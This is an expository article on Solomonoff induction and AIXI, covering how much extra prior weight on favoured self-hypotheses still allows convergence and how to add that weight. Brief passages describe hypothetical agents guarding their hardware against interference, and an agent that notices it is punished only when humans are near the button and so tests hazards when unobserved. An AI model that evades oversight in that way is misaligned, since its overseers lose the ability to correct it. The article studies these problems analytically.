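# Solomonoff induction with a privileged prior: how much extra weight on favoured hypotheses still allows convergence to the truth

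## Solomonoff induction and the question of extra prior weight

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of observations will continue. It considers every pattern that a computer program could generate, gives more initial weight to those with shorter programs, and shifts weight towards those that keep predicting well. Ray Solomonoff outlined the idea in a 1960 report and developed it in two 1964 papers. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue that it largely solves the old problem of how to reason from past observations to future ones.

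Solomonoff induction gives simpler hypotheses more prior weight. A designer may want to give some hypotheses more weight than their simplicity warrants, for instance those describing an agent's own hardware. If the designer is wrong, evidence has to overcome the extra weight, and may be unable to if that weight is too large.

### Hypotheses as programs

The data are a string of bits, $x = x_1x_2\ldots x_n$, and the task is to put a probability on the next bit. Using bits loses little generality, because anything a computer can store can be turned into a sequence of bits (Leike, 2016, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*). A hypothesis is a program that assigns a probability to every possible string, or the probability distribution that the program computes. "Always 1" assigns probability 1 to any run of 1s and probability 0 to everything else. "Fair coin" assigns $2^{-n}$ to each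 string of $n$ bits. A hypothesis can also combine a deterministic rule with randomness, as in a sequence whose even-numbered bits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered bits are random (Gács and Vitányi, 2011, *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*).

Each hypothesis has a prior weight $w$, its share of belief before any data arrive. The weights come from running a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) on coin flips instead of a written program. A program of $\ell$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell}$, the chance that the flips spell it out. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program twenty bits longer has about a millionth of the weight.

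Adding up these chances gives a probability for the data themselves:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,\in\,U^{-1}(x)}2^{-|p|}$$

Here $U$ is the machine, $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and $U^{-1}(x)$ is the set of programs that make $U$ print output beginning with $x$. The set excludes any program with a shorter prefix that also makes $U$ print such output, so a program and its extensions are not both counted.

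The early work behind the formula had few rigorous results, as Solomonoff (1964) acknowledged in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*. That paper discussed four models of induction, one of them a Bayesian scheme with weights based on program lengths. The weights were also a problem, because there are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits. If every string counts as a program with weight $2^{-n}$, each length contributes a total of 1 and the sum over all lengths is infinite. Gács and Vitányi recount that the 1960 report reduced the weights of longer strings by an ad hoc factor. Later work solved the problem with monotone machines, which read input and write output from left to right and never erase anything.

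The reference machine is the machine whose program lengths fix the weights. The theory doesn't specify which machine to use, and a pattern that needs 50 bits on one may need 5,000 on another. Any universal machine can imitate any other once it has read a fixed preamble, so changing the machine alters the probabilities by no more than a constant factor. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, warns against relying too much on this bound, because the factor is constant only if both machines are fixed before the sequence grows. Someone who picks the machines after seeing a given sequence can make its two probabilities differ by any factor. The starting weights therefore depend on a human choice even before anyone deliberately favours a hypothesis.

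### One update by hand

Bayesian updating moves belief around as data arrive. Multiply the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that it gave to what happened, then rescale so that the weights sum to one again. The result is the posterior weight:

$$w(\nu\mid x)=\frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(x)}{\xi(x)}$$

where $\nu(x)$ is the probability that hypothesis $\nu$ assigns to the data $x$, and $\xi(x)$ is the weighted total of such probabilities over all hypotheses.

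Suppose that on a toy machine the program for "fair coin" is two bits long, which gives it a weight of 1/4, and the program for "always 1" is three bits long, which gives it a weight of 1/8. The remaining 5/8 is spread over other hypotheses and doesn't affect the odds between these two. The observations are all 1s.

| 1s observed | "Always 1": weight × probability | "Fair coin": weight × probability | Odds, "always 1" to "fair coin" |
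|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1 to 2 |
| 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 to 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 4 to 1 |
| 5 | 1/8 | 1/128 | 16 to 1 |

Every 1 doubles the odds of "always 1" against "fair coin", because "always 1" assigns it probability 1 and "fair coin" assigns it 1/2. If these were the only two hypotheses, their posterior weights after five 1s would be 16/17 and 1/17. The predictor then averages the two forecasts by their posterior weights, which puts the probability of another 1 at $\frac{16}{17}\cdot 1+\frac{1}{17}\cdot\frac12=\frac{33}{34}$, or about 97 per cent.

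If the sixth bit is a 0, the weight of "always 1" drops to zero and stays there, because updating only multiplies the current weight. A hypothesis that starts at zero stays there for the same reason, and as Leike puts it, no evidence whatsoever can then change the reasoner's mind.

### The universal mixture

Solomonoff induction performs this update on all hypotheses at once, and the difficulty is deciding which hypotheses to include. No program can list all computable probability distributions, which would be the natural class to use. If one could, a second program could use the list to construct a computable distribution that differs from every entry. Around 1970, Leonid Levin solved this problem by widening the class in two ways.

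Levin's class allows for programs that stop producing output. The probabilities of such a program may add up to less than one, and mathematicians call an assignment of this kind a semimeasure. In symbols, $\nu$ is a semimeasure if

$$\nu(\epsilon)\le 1\quad\text{and}\quad \nu(x0)+\nu(x1)\le\nu(x)\ \text{ for every string } x,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the empty string. A program that prints 101 and then runs for ever without printing anything more assigns probability 1 to 101, and probability 0 to both 1010 and 1011. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* compares the missing probability to the possibility that the universe ends. Sterkenburg is sceptical of such readings, on the ground that one could just as well encode the end of the universe in the bits, and treats the semimeasure mainly as a formal device.

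Hypotheses in the class also need only be lower semicomputable, a weaker condition than computability. This means that some program can approximate a hypothesis's probabilities from below, but it need not give a bound on the remaining error. Formally, there is a computable function $f(x,s)$ that never decreases as the number of steps $s$ grows and whose limit is $\nu(x)$. The coin-flip probability $M$ is an example. An algorithm can run all programs in parallel and add each program's weight to a running estimate once its output begins with $x$. The estimate never decreases and converges to $M(x)$, but nobody can tell how much weight is still to be added, because a program that has printed nothing so far may print $x$ later.

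A program can list the members of this wider class as $\nu_1,\nu_2,\ldots$, and their weighted sum is the universal mixture:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w(\nu_i)\,\nu_i(x),\qquad w(\nu_i)>0,\qquad \sum_i w(\nu_i)\le 1.$$

A standard choice of weight is $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where the Kolmogorov complexity $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$. Hutter (2000), in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*, writes this mixture as equal to the sum over programs up to a constant factor. Sterkenburg states a sharper theorem that, under some technical conditions, varying the reference machine gives exactly the same predictors as varying a computable set of weights.

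The mixture has a property called dominance. A mixture dominates a hypothesis if its probability for every string is at least a fixed positive fraction of that hypothesis's probability:

$$\xi(x)\ge c\,\nu(x)\quad\text{for all } x,\ \text{with one constant } c>0.$$

A weighted sum dominates every hypothesis to which it gives positive weight. None of its terms is negative, so dropping all but one leaves $\xi(x)\ge w(\nu)\,\nu(x)$, and the constant is the prior weight $w(\nu)$. Dominance can fail between two of the toy hypotheses. "Fair coin" assigns probability $2^{-n}$ to a run of $n$ 1s and "always 1" assigns it probability 1, so the ratio of the first to the second eventually falls below any positive constant. "Fair coin" therefore does not dominate "always 1", but any mixture that gives "always 1" a weight of 1/8 does. Game theorists say that a prior contains a grain of truth if it gives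 positive weight to the process that generates the data.

### Why no computer can run it

The predicted probability that bit $b$ follows the string $x$ is $M(xb)/M(x)$. A program can approximate both numbers from below, but the ratio of the estimates can rise or fall as they increase. So although the estimates of $M$ are never too high, the estimated prediction can be too high or too low.

A cleverer method of calculation would not help either. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic, and Sterkenburg gives a short version of it. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence on which it fails. At each step, we calculate the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and write down a bit to which it assigns a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor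 never converges on it. A predictor that succeeds on all computable sequences therefore cannot be computable.

In a 2009 abstract in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff maintains that the incomputability of his method "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". Sterkenburg replies that any computable approximation loses the method's one distinctive virtue, its success on every computable source. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that two replies given by the method's defenders conflict. They answer the worry about the choice of machine by pointing out that different Solomonoff priors come to agree as data accumulate, and they answer the worry about incomputability by pointing to approximations, but two approximations need not come to agree. Similarly, a proof that evidence will correct a badly chosen prior in the ideal predictor does not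 automatically carry over to a program that approximates it.

### Two meanings of convergence

In 1978 Solomonoff proved the theorem that the early papers lacked. It assumes that the data come from some computable distribution $\mu$. The expected error at each step is the squared difference between $M$'s probability for the next symbol and $\mu$'s, averaged over the data that $\mu$ might produce. These expected errors add up to a finite total over the infinite sequence, so they must shrink towards zero. According to Gács and Vitányi, the proof needs only the fact that $M$ dominates every computable distribution, which Levin had shown.

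The theorem establishes predictive convergence: the probabilities for the next observation approach the true ones. "Convergence to the correct hypothesis" can also mean identification, in which the posterior weight of the true hypothesis itself approaches one:

$$\text{predictive convergence:}\quad \xi(b\mid x_{1:n})-\mu(b\mid x_{1:n})\to 0$$

$$\text{identification:}\quad w(\mu\mid x_{1:n})\to 1$$

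with probability one when $\mu$ generates the data, where $x_{1:n}$ stands for the first $n$ observations. Statisticians know identification as posterior consistency. *A taxonomy of estimator consistency on discrete estimation problems* (2019) describes it, for discrete sets of hypotheses, as the concentration of all probability mass precisely on the true value.

Predictions can be accurate even if belief never settles on the true hypothesis. Suppose two hypotheses, "fair coin" and "a 1 first, then a fair coin", start with equal weight. If the first bit is a 1, the odds move to 2 to 1 in favour of the second hypothesis. They never move again, because both hypotheses give every later bit probability one half. If the plain fair coin is the truth, its share of their combined weight stays at one third forever, although the forecasts after the first bit are perfect. Something similar happens with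 the minimum description length method, which at each step selects the single hypothesis that gives the shortest combined code for itself and the data. Its predictions converge to the truth when its list of candidates includes the truth, but Leike notes that the hypothesis it selects can change infinitely often.

Rathmanner and Hutter hold that only predictions matter for making decisions, not the models behind them. This view is reasonable for weather forecasts, but it is less obviously right when a designer wants an agent to have the correct account of its own machinery.

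### The designer's question

Because prior weights halve with every bit, hypotheses with long descriptions start with very little weight. According to Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an online encyclopedia article, the mixture contains an exact copy of the reader, with a very low starting weight because it is so complex. A self-hypothesis, which describes an agent's own algorithm, hardware or future behaviour, has the same problem. If it takes a million more bits to describe than its rivals, it starts at a disadvantage of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ to 1. A designer who believes the self-hypothesis, or who thinks the agent cannot act safely without it, may prefer a privileged prior, which is a universal mixture with extra weight on chosen hypotheses.

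The mathematics allows extra weight on favoured hypotheses. Sterkenburg argues that the reliability of Solomonoff's predictor comes from dominance, and that it is unclear what the preference for simplicity adds. If so, the simplicity weights are one option among many. But the weights cannot sum to more than one, so if they already sum to one, giving more to a favoured hypothesis means taking some from others, possibly including the true one.

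In the toy example, "fair coin" began with an advantage of 2 to 1, and a single observation erased it. A designer could instead set the advantage at a billion to one, or give "always 1" no weight at all, in which case no run of 1s could raise its probability above zero. How much weight can a designer add to chosen hypotheses before evidence can no longer correct a mistake? The answer may depend on whether correction means predicting accurately or identifying the truth. It may also differ for an agent that has to represent itself, or whose actions determine what it observes. The problem has no settled name, but it can be studied using theorems on universal prediction, papers on agents that are part of the world they model, and an online debate from 2013 and 2014 about whether a Solomonoff reasoner could ever come to believe that its own hardware exists.

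## Why an agent might need a prior that favours hypotheses about itself

The case for favouring an agent's hypotheses about itself comes mainly from a series of posts by Rob Bensinger on the forum LessWrong in 2013 and 2014, based on ideas that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky first posted on Facebook. The posts are about naturalized induction, the problem of how to design a reasoner that treats its own computations as processes in the world. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) presents the argument as a dialogue between "Rob", who speaks for Yudkowsky and Bensinger, and "Xia", an invented defender of Solomonoff induction.

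AIXI is an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined by joining Solomonoff's method to a rule for choosing actions. At each step the agent sends out an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a number called the reward. Hutter suggests that a human could supply the reward by pressing a button. A hypothesis is now a program that reads actions and prints percepts. AIXI reweights the programs by how well they predicted the percepts so far, then takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward. Its beliefs are a universal mixture over such programs:

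$$\xi^{AI}(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

where $e$ stands for percepts and $a$ for actions. The hypotheses assign probabilities only to what stands before the double bar. They take the actions behind it as input.

### The argument against AIXI

Bensinger starts from what that double bar leaves out. Only percepts and actions pass between agent and world. He calls such a reasoner Cartesian, after Descartes, who held that the mind could exist without the body. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), the second of whom invented AIXI, also call it a Cartesian dualist. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is simulating the player. In AIXI's model, nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite the agent's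 policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents of this kind dualistic and contrasts them with embedded agents, which are smaller than their environment and made of similar parts.

The argument also depends on AIXI's own computation not being among its hypotheses. It is not among them because every program in the mixture is lower semicomputable, and AIXI is not. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing a second AIXI falls outside the class for the same reason. The computable variant AIXItl considers only programs up to a length $l$ and a running time $t$, but it needs on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$ steps for each action, so it runs too long to be one of the programs it considers.

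Xia objects that AIXI can still have self-models. If the machine has a scanner that reports the state of each of its transistors, the programs that predict the reports well will have to describe the hardware. Bensinger grants that AIXI could predict the scanner's reports correctly. But the formula that selects its actions assumes that every future action will come from the same calculation on an intact memory, and no percept can change the formula.

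AIXI will therefore misjudge any event that acts on its computation directly instead of through its percepts. In the best-known example, someone with unlimited computing power builds AIXI, rewards it for scientific exploration and lets it design its own experiments. It drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. Bensinger guesses that an AIXI with a long history in a laboratory would expect to keep seeing the laboratory, and that one with experience of a dirty camera lens might even expect a clearer picture once the camera was gone.

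Damage and upgrades raise the same difficulty. A change that erased part of the agent's memory would alter its later choices, which the formula treats as fixed. A faster processor is valuable because it improves later choices, but the formula cannot represent that improvement. AIXI would install one only if its trainers had rewarded similar behaviour.

### Why "my inputs will end" starts behind

AIXI can represent the end of its inputs to some extent, because the universal mixture contains programs that stop producing output. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) interprets the missing probability in AIXI's mixture as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. The remaining part of Bensinger's complaint is about how much weight the mixture gives to this possibility.

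Bensinger makes the point in words, but it is easy to write as odds. Let $\nu_{\text{on}}$ be a program that accounts for all the percepts so far and predicts more of the same. Let $\nu_{\text{end}}$ be a program that agrees with it until the anvil lands and then stops, and suppose that this exception takes $k$ extra bits to write. For any history $x$ before the impact,

$$\frac{w(\nu_{\text{end}}\mid x)}{w(\nu_{\text{on}}\mid x)}=2^{-k}\cdot\frac{\nu_{\text{end}}(x)}{\nu_{\text{on}}(x)}=2^{-k},$$

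because the two programs give $x$ the same probability. The length of the history makes no difference. If $k$ is 20, the odds against $\nu_{\text{end}}$ are about a million to one after the first observation and after the billionth. The programs first disagree about the percept that follows the impact, and if $\nu_{\text{end}}$ is correct there will be no agent left to receive it.

The conclusion depends on the size of $k$, which nobody in the debate established. One reader of the posts offered a partial argument. If a program halts when the anvil lands, redirecting its halt instruction to any other instruction produces a program that is no longer than the original and agrees with it about every percept so far. A halting program therefore always has non-halting rivals that are about as short. This shows that the halting hypothesis must share its weight with rivals, but not that it is a million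 times less likely than they are.

Another commenter asked why Bensinger was so sure that a mistaken view of one's own embodiment makes for a shorter program than a correct one. A program might simulate a physical world and read the percepts off a simulated sensor. When the simulated anvil crushes the sensor, there may be nothing left to read, and the program would then need an extra clause to keep producing percepts. For a program of that kind, $k$ could be zero or even negative.

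### Bridge hypotheses

Bensinger's remedy is to change what the prior is about. AIXI in effect looks for the simplest program that could print its percepts. Bensinger would have a reasoner look instead for the simplest lawful universe in which its data are likely, together with a bridge hypothesis, a rule that says how the data arise by linking states of the physical world to the agent's own perceptions and computations.

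An earlier post in the series, *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, illustrates the idea with an imaginary agent called Cai. Cai receives colours in groups of four, CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY (for cyan, magenta and yellow), and has to predict the next group. It assumes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid, that every tile is black, white or grey, and that the four colours report the states of its four neighbours. Two hypotheses fit the data:

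| | Bridge | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow, grey looks magenta | Grey and white neighbours swap shades, with several further rules and exceptions |
| Hypothesis B | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan | Grey and white neighbours swap shades, and nothing else changes |

Hypothesis A has the simpler bridge and Hypothesis B the simpler physics, and they predict different colours in future. The posts give no formula for choosing between them, but a natural one in the spirit of Solomonoff would charge for both parts:

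$$w(P,B)\ \propto\ 2^{-K(P)-K(B)}$$

where $P$ is the physics and $B$ is the bridge. Both charges matter. If bridges cost nothing, a single apricot could serve as the whole universe, with a special rule tying each of its atoms to some complicated experience. If they cost too much, the cheapest world is one whose objects have exactly the shape of the agent's sensations.

AIXI also has a bridge, but it is fixed. When an environment program writes a 3, AIXI receives a 3, and it gives no weight to any other link between the two. A designer could write a better bridge into the agent as an axiom. Bensinger advises against this because the designer isn't certain how the agent's perceptions arise from its hardware, and because the hardware may change. He wants bridges to be beliefs that evidence can revise, and a hypothesis is given extra weight instead of certainty for the same reason.

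With a suitable bridge hypothesis, which links the agent's percepts to a particular computer, the agent can predict its own death without adding a special exception. It already has other reasons to accept that its percepts depend on that computer and that anvils crush computers, and together these claims imply that an anvil could end its percepts.

Whether such a prior would do better was an open question. Xia suggests that the alternative might be even more flawed than AIXI and too informal for the flaws to show, which Rob calls a completely reasonable worry. As evidence that something better is possible, Rob points out that humans don't drop anvils on their own heads. A reader replied that their own children would have made that kind of fatal mistake if nobody had been watching them. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel later proposed a formal theory of naturalized induction called infra-Bayesian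 physicalism, which Kosoy discusses in the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

### Replies from AIXI's defenders

Bensinger published comments on the posts from three unnamed AIXI researchers. One denied that death is hard to represent, because for a predictor of percepts there is no real distinction between receiving nothing more and receiving a fixed input, such as a black screen, with a fixed reward for ever. Every computable future of that kind is among AIXI's hypotheses. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* later proved a theorem to this effect: for an agent that maximises value, the end of all percepts is equivalent to a permanent state with zero reward.

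Xia raises this reply in the dialogue, pointing out that a Solomonoff inductor shown 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 would give high weight to the continuation 2, 0, 0, 0 and so on, so an endless null input can be a likely prediction. Bensinger accepts the example but doubts that a real history would resemble it. In the agent's past, every run of zeros has eventually given way to a one and every punishment has ended. The simplest program that fits that history is unlikely to predict unending zeros after a jump off a cliff. Similarly, he suggests, few people who suffered a morning of bizarre injuries while making toast would conclude that the next attempt will make the universe cease to exist.

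The same researcher argued that no learner knows the effect of a danger it hasn't experienced. An agent that hasn't yet learned that falling anvils are harmful is at risk whether or not it can represent its own algorithm, as is a human who hasn't learned this. A commenter on the forum traced the problem to irreversible actions. Where one mistake can be final, trial and error is not enough, and the learner needs prior knowledge, which in humans is partly innate. This reasoning supports the view that AIXI has no special defect, but it also suggests that an unmodified simplicity prior may be the wrong one to start with, which is close to an argument for a privileged prior.

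Bensinger answers that humans avoid death without having experienced it because they have seen others die and regard themselves as the same kind of thing. AIXI can watch an anvil crush a robot and predict the robot's fate, but in his view it cannot infer anything about itself from that, even if the robot is its physical twin. A commenter countered with an agent that runs on machines in several cities and pools their data. When someone destroys a machine, the inputs from that city go blank and actions there stop having an effect. The agent could learn to protect its machines without any concept of a self, because losing them reduces its reward. The counterexample is sound for such an agent, but it depends on the losses being partial, and an agent with a single body doesn't get to observe a series of partial losses.

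Hutter thinks the anvil problem will not matter in practice, according to a commenter who discussed it with him, because the agent will form a model of its body by watching itself act, much as a person writing can see their own hand. The model would cover the hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores the agent's actions.

How much that exception matters depends on how the agent is defined to treat its past actions. Suppose engineers interfere with the processor, so that the left arm moves when the calculation called for the right. The most direct extension of AIXI to such cases takes the recorded actions as given, so it learns nothing about its environment from the interference. A modified agent could recompute what it would have chosen at each step and compare this with what its camera shows. Interference with the processor would then appear as a regularity in its percepts,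 and programs linking that interference to lost reward would gain weight. Harmless tampering during training might therefore lead the agent to protect its hardware from threats such as a falling anvil.

Bensinger doubts that training is a solution in general. Training teaches an agent what its trainers consider dangerous, so the agent is still drawn to hazards they overlooked. The agent may also notice that it is punished only when a human hand is near the punishment button, which gives it a reason to test a cliff edge when nobody is there.

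Xia's most ambitious reply is that the mixture already contains whatever Bensinger could build. Any naturalistic reasoner that runs on a computer is a program, so the mixture dominates it. If naturalistic reasoning predicts better, the mixture will come to predict about as well. Bensinger responds that the mixture can contain a good predictor without giving it much weight. A machine that ran every program and never updated would contain a copy of him too. A naturalistic program has to predict percepts better than its rivals to gain weight, and he maintains that for every such program there are simpler ones that match its record so far and then make non-naturalistic predictions. This repeats the argument about $k$, including its unproved step.

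### Three diagnoses

The two sides often misunderstand each other because "AIXI lacks the right hypothesis about itself" can mean several things, which need to be treated differently.

An agent may have the right hypothesis about itself but give it too little weight. For example, the mixture includes programs that stop, so it includes the hypothesis "My inputs will end when the anvil lands". If the prior odds of this hypothesis relative to its rival are one to $2^{20}$, a designer can make the two equally likely by multiplying its relative weight by $2^{20}$. One commenter proposed raising the prior probability of programs with a halt instruction. Bensinger told another commenter that AIXI's hypotheses include experts who could advise it on how to behave like a naturalist, and that the problem is their prior probability.

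Another objection is that the hypothesis is missing from the agent's class. For example, "The machine in this room runs AIXI" has zero weight if "AIXI" means the exact, incomputable algorithm, so multiplying its weight by any factor has no effect. A designer could add the hypothesis by hand, but this would change the mixture and so define a new agent, while the hypothesis would still describe the old one. Wyeth and Hutter discuss constructions based on reflective oracles, and a related agent called Self-AIXI, that avoid this problem by using a class that can include the agent's own policy.

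Finally, the prior may include the hypothesis as a description of a world but not as a claim about which part of that world is "me". A program can describe a laboratory in full detail, including a computer that runs a good approximation of AIXI, without implying that this computer is making the predictions. Philosophers call claims such as "I am here" indexical, because their truth depends on who makes them. In Bensinger's summary, AIXI can entertain every physical hypothesis but not every indexical one. Multiplying the program's weight by a billion would make the agent more confident that the laboratory contains such a computer, but it would not change what the program outputs after an anvil has crushed that computer.

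One commenter tried to express the indexical claim within AIXI's own terms. Some programs use the agent's next action but ignore all later ones, which are instead chosen by a subroutine called AGENT inside the simulated world. If such a program is right, damage to AGENT reduces future reward, so the real agent has a reason to prevent it. Where this translation works, the missing indexical claim becomes an ordinary hypothesis that can be given extra weight. For AIXI the translation can only be approximate, because the subroutine has to be computable and AIXI is not. The commenter also asked how an agent could learn to favour these programs in a world where some mistakes cannot be undone, and suggested that humans do so through innate priors and tutoring.

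Extra prior weight alone therefore helps only when a hypothesis the agent already has is weighted too low. It cannot add a missing hypothesis, and it cannot help an agent work out which part of a world it occupies unless some hypothesis already specifies that location in a way that affects predictions.

### Where observation cannot reach

Even where extra weight is the right treatment, an agent's continued survival reduces the weight on hypotheses that predict its destruction. Suppose the chance of destruction at each step is 1 per cent under one hypothesis and zero under a rival. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the first against the second by 0.99, so after 1,000 steps the odds have shifted by a factor of about 23,000 in favour of the second. Any agent that survives this long will get this result, even if the 1 per cent figure was correct and it survived by luck.

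*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves that, along the history AIXI actually lives through, its estimate of the probability of death goes to zero, whatever the true probability is. If a designer adds weight to a general warning that the world is dangerous, the agent will discount the warning as it survives, even if the warning is true.

Actions that the agent never takes are another matter, and the paper gives an example in which AIXI keeps a high estimate of death for them. Here the designer's extra weight is most useful. Enough weight on "the anvil ends my inputs" makes the agent leave the anvil alone. The hypothesis and its rival then go on agreeing about every percept, so their odds stay where the designer set them. They would stay there just as firmly if the designer were wrong. Suppose the favoured hypothesis says that a harmless door is deadly. The agent avoids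 the door, and so never receives the percept that would correct the mistake. (Theorists call a prior dogmatic if it locks an agent's behaviour in this way.)

The agent might get indirect evidence by watching other computers pass through the door, or watching anvils fall on them. These observations bear on its own case only if a bridge hypothesis ties its percepts to a machine of the same kind. Engineers can partly test the bridge by holding a magnet to a fuse, or by altering a few memory cells and restoring them. But no agent can observe its own destruction and then update on the result, so it has to extrapolate from milder damage, and how it extrapolates depends on its prior.

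## Ways of giving chosen hypotheses extra weight

Suppose an agent already has the right hypothesis about itself but gives it too little weight. A designer can mix more of that hypothesis into the prior, change the reference machine so that the hypothesis has a short program, supply background knowledge that makes the hypothesis easy to describe, or multiply its weight by a chosen factor. These methods overlap heavily. Published theorems establish part of the overlap, and short calculations establish the rest.

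### Mixing

The most direct method sets aside a favoured share $q$ of the total weight for a hypothesis $\rho$ and leaves the rest to the universal mixture $\xi$:

$$\xi'(x)=(1-q)\,\xi(x)+q\,\rho(x),\qquad 0\le q<1.$$

The weight of $\rho$ rises from $w(\rho)$ to $(1-q)\,w(\rho)+q$. Every other hypothesis keeps a fraction $1-q$ of its old weight, so the odds among the others do not change. On the toy machine from the start, favouring "always 1" with a share of one half has this effect:

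| Hypothesis | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| "Always 1" | 1/8 | 9/16 |
| "Fair coin" | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| All others together | 5/8 | 5/16 |

"Always 1" began at odds of 1 to 2 against "fair coin" and now leads it by 9 to 2.

Much smaller shares can be enough. In the anvil example, the hypothesis that the inputs will end had about a millionth of the weight of its rival. If the rival has a weight of $2^{-30}$, a favoured share of roughly $2^{-30}$, or one part in a billion, gives the two about equal weight. A designer needs a large share only if the favourite must also outweigh simple hypotheses.

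To favour several hypotheses at once, let $\rho$ be the mixture $\sum_j v_j\rho_j$, where the $v_j$ sum to one. Each $\rho_j$ then receives extra weight $q\,v_j$.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that mixing in this way produces another universal mixture. Their "mixing mixtures" lemma requires $q$ to be a rational number below one, and both $\rho$ and the original weights to be lower semicomputable. The proof writes down the new weights:

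$$w'(\nu)=(1-q)\,w(\nu)+q\,\mathbb 1[\nu=\rho],$$

where the last factor is 1 for the favourite and 0 for everything else. These weights are positive, sum to at most one, and can be approximated from below by a program. The lemma covers hypotheses that take an agent's actions as input, and plain sequence prediction is the case in which there is only one possible action. Leike and Hutter used it to construct priors under which AIXI behaves badly, including one that locks the agent into an arbitrary policy.

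### Changing the reference machine

A designer can get the same result without setting weights explicitly, by choosing a machine on which the favoured hypothesis has a short program. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example. An ordinary universal machine almost certainly has no short program for a string $s$ of a million random bits, so it prints $s$ with a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ when fed coin flips. A second machine prints $s$ if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise runs the rest of the input on the ordinary machine. This machine prints $s$ with a probability above one half, but it is still universal, because it can run any of the ordinary machine's programs with a 1 placed in front.

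The construction extends to prefixes of any length. Let $T$ be a machine that produces sequences distributed according to $\rho$ when fed coin flips. Build a machine $U'$ that first reads $c$ bits. If they are all 0, it runs the rest of the input on the old machine $U$. If they form any of the other $2^c-1$ patterns, it runs the rest on $T$. Coin flips produce $c$ zeros with probability $2^{-c}$, so for every non-empty string $x$

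$$M'(x)=2^{-c}M(x)+\left(1-2^{-c}\right)\rho(x).$$

This is mixing with $q=1-2^{-c}$. A one-bit prefix gives the favourite a share of one half, a three-bit prefix gives it 7/8, and a ten-bit prefix gives it about 99.9 per cent. Each extra bit halves the share left for everything else. For a small share, the designer can instead make $k$ of the $2^c$ patterns lead to $T$ and the rest lead to $U$, which gives the favourite a share of $k/2^c$.

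General bounds on the effect of changing machines do not rule out such extreme cases. Li and Teng (2026) use the weights $2^{-K(\nu)}/Z$ in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, where $Z$ makes them sum to one. If changing machines alters the length of each hypothesis's shortest program by at most $c$ bits, the numerator and $Z$ each change by a factor of at most $2^c$, so the normalised weight changes by a factor of at most $4^c$. For Müller's two machines, $c$ is about a million, so the bound barely limits how much the weights can change.

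Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that there is a machine for every list of weights, provided that the weights are positive, lower semicomputable and sum to at most one. Their proof breaks each weight into powers of two and gives the hypothesis a code word for each piece. A weight of 5/8, for example, is 1/2 plus 1/8, so that hypothesis gets a one-bit and a three-bit code word. Because the weights sum to at most one, the code words can be chosen so that none is the beginning of another. They also proved the converse, that the coin-flip probabilities of every universal machine form a universal mixture. This equivalence, which Sterkenburg states in a more general form, holds for every string except the empty one. A designer can therefore choose a machine instead of setting the weights directly and get the same result.

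### Supplying background knowledge

Designers may know a great deal about the agent's hardware without wanting to pick a number for $q$. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, describes two ways to use such background knowledge, which he calls $y$. One puts $y$ on an extra input tape that every program can read. The weights become

$$w_y(\nu)=2^{-K(\nu\mid y)},$$

where $K(\nu\mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$ with $y$ available. Suppose that a self-hypothesis takes a million bits to describe, and that nearly all of them spell out the agent's circuit diagram and source code. If $y$ contains those files, the program only has to refer to them, and the description might shrink to 50 bits.

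Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, make this the standard case. They measure how accessible a piece of information is by the length of the shortest pointer to it. The words "Text of Hamlet" are a sufficient pointer for a reader who knows where to find a copy. A reasoner's "information vantage point" is everything it can already consult. For an AI program that works through a computer's command line, this includes the files on that computer, among them the program's own code.

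Hutter remarks that extra knowledge $y$ "never misguides". A program can ignore $y$, so $K(\nu\mid y)$ exceeds $K(\nu)$ by at most a constant. Even a false $y$ therefore lowers the weight of the true hypothesis by at most a constant factor.

The method is less precise than mixing, because $y$ shortens every description that can refer to it. It shortens "The computer in these files, which an anvil can destroy", but also "The computer in these files, which will go on receiving inputs whatever hits it". The anvil example depended on the $k$ extra bits that separated the two hypotheses. A circuit diagram shortens both descriptions and leaves $k$ unchanged, unless it also makes the exception easier to state.

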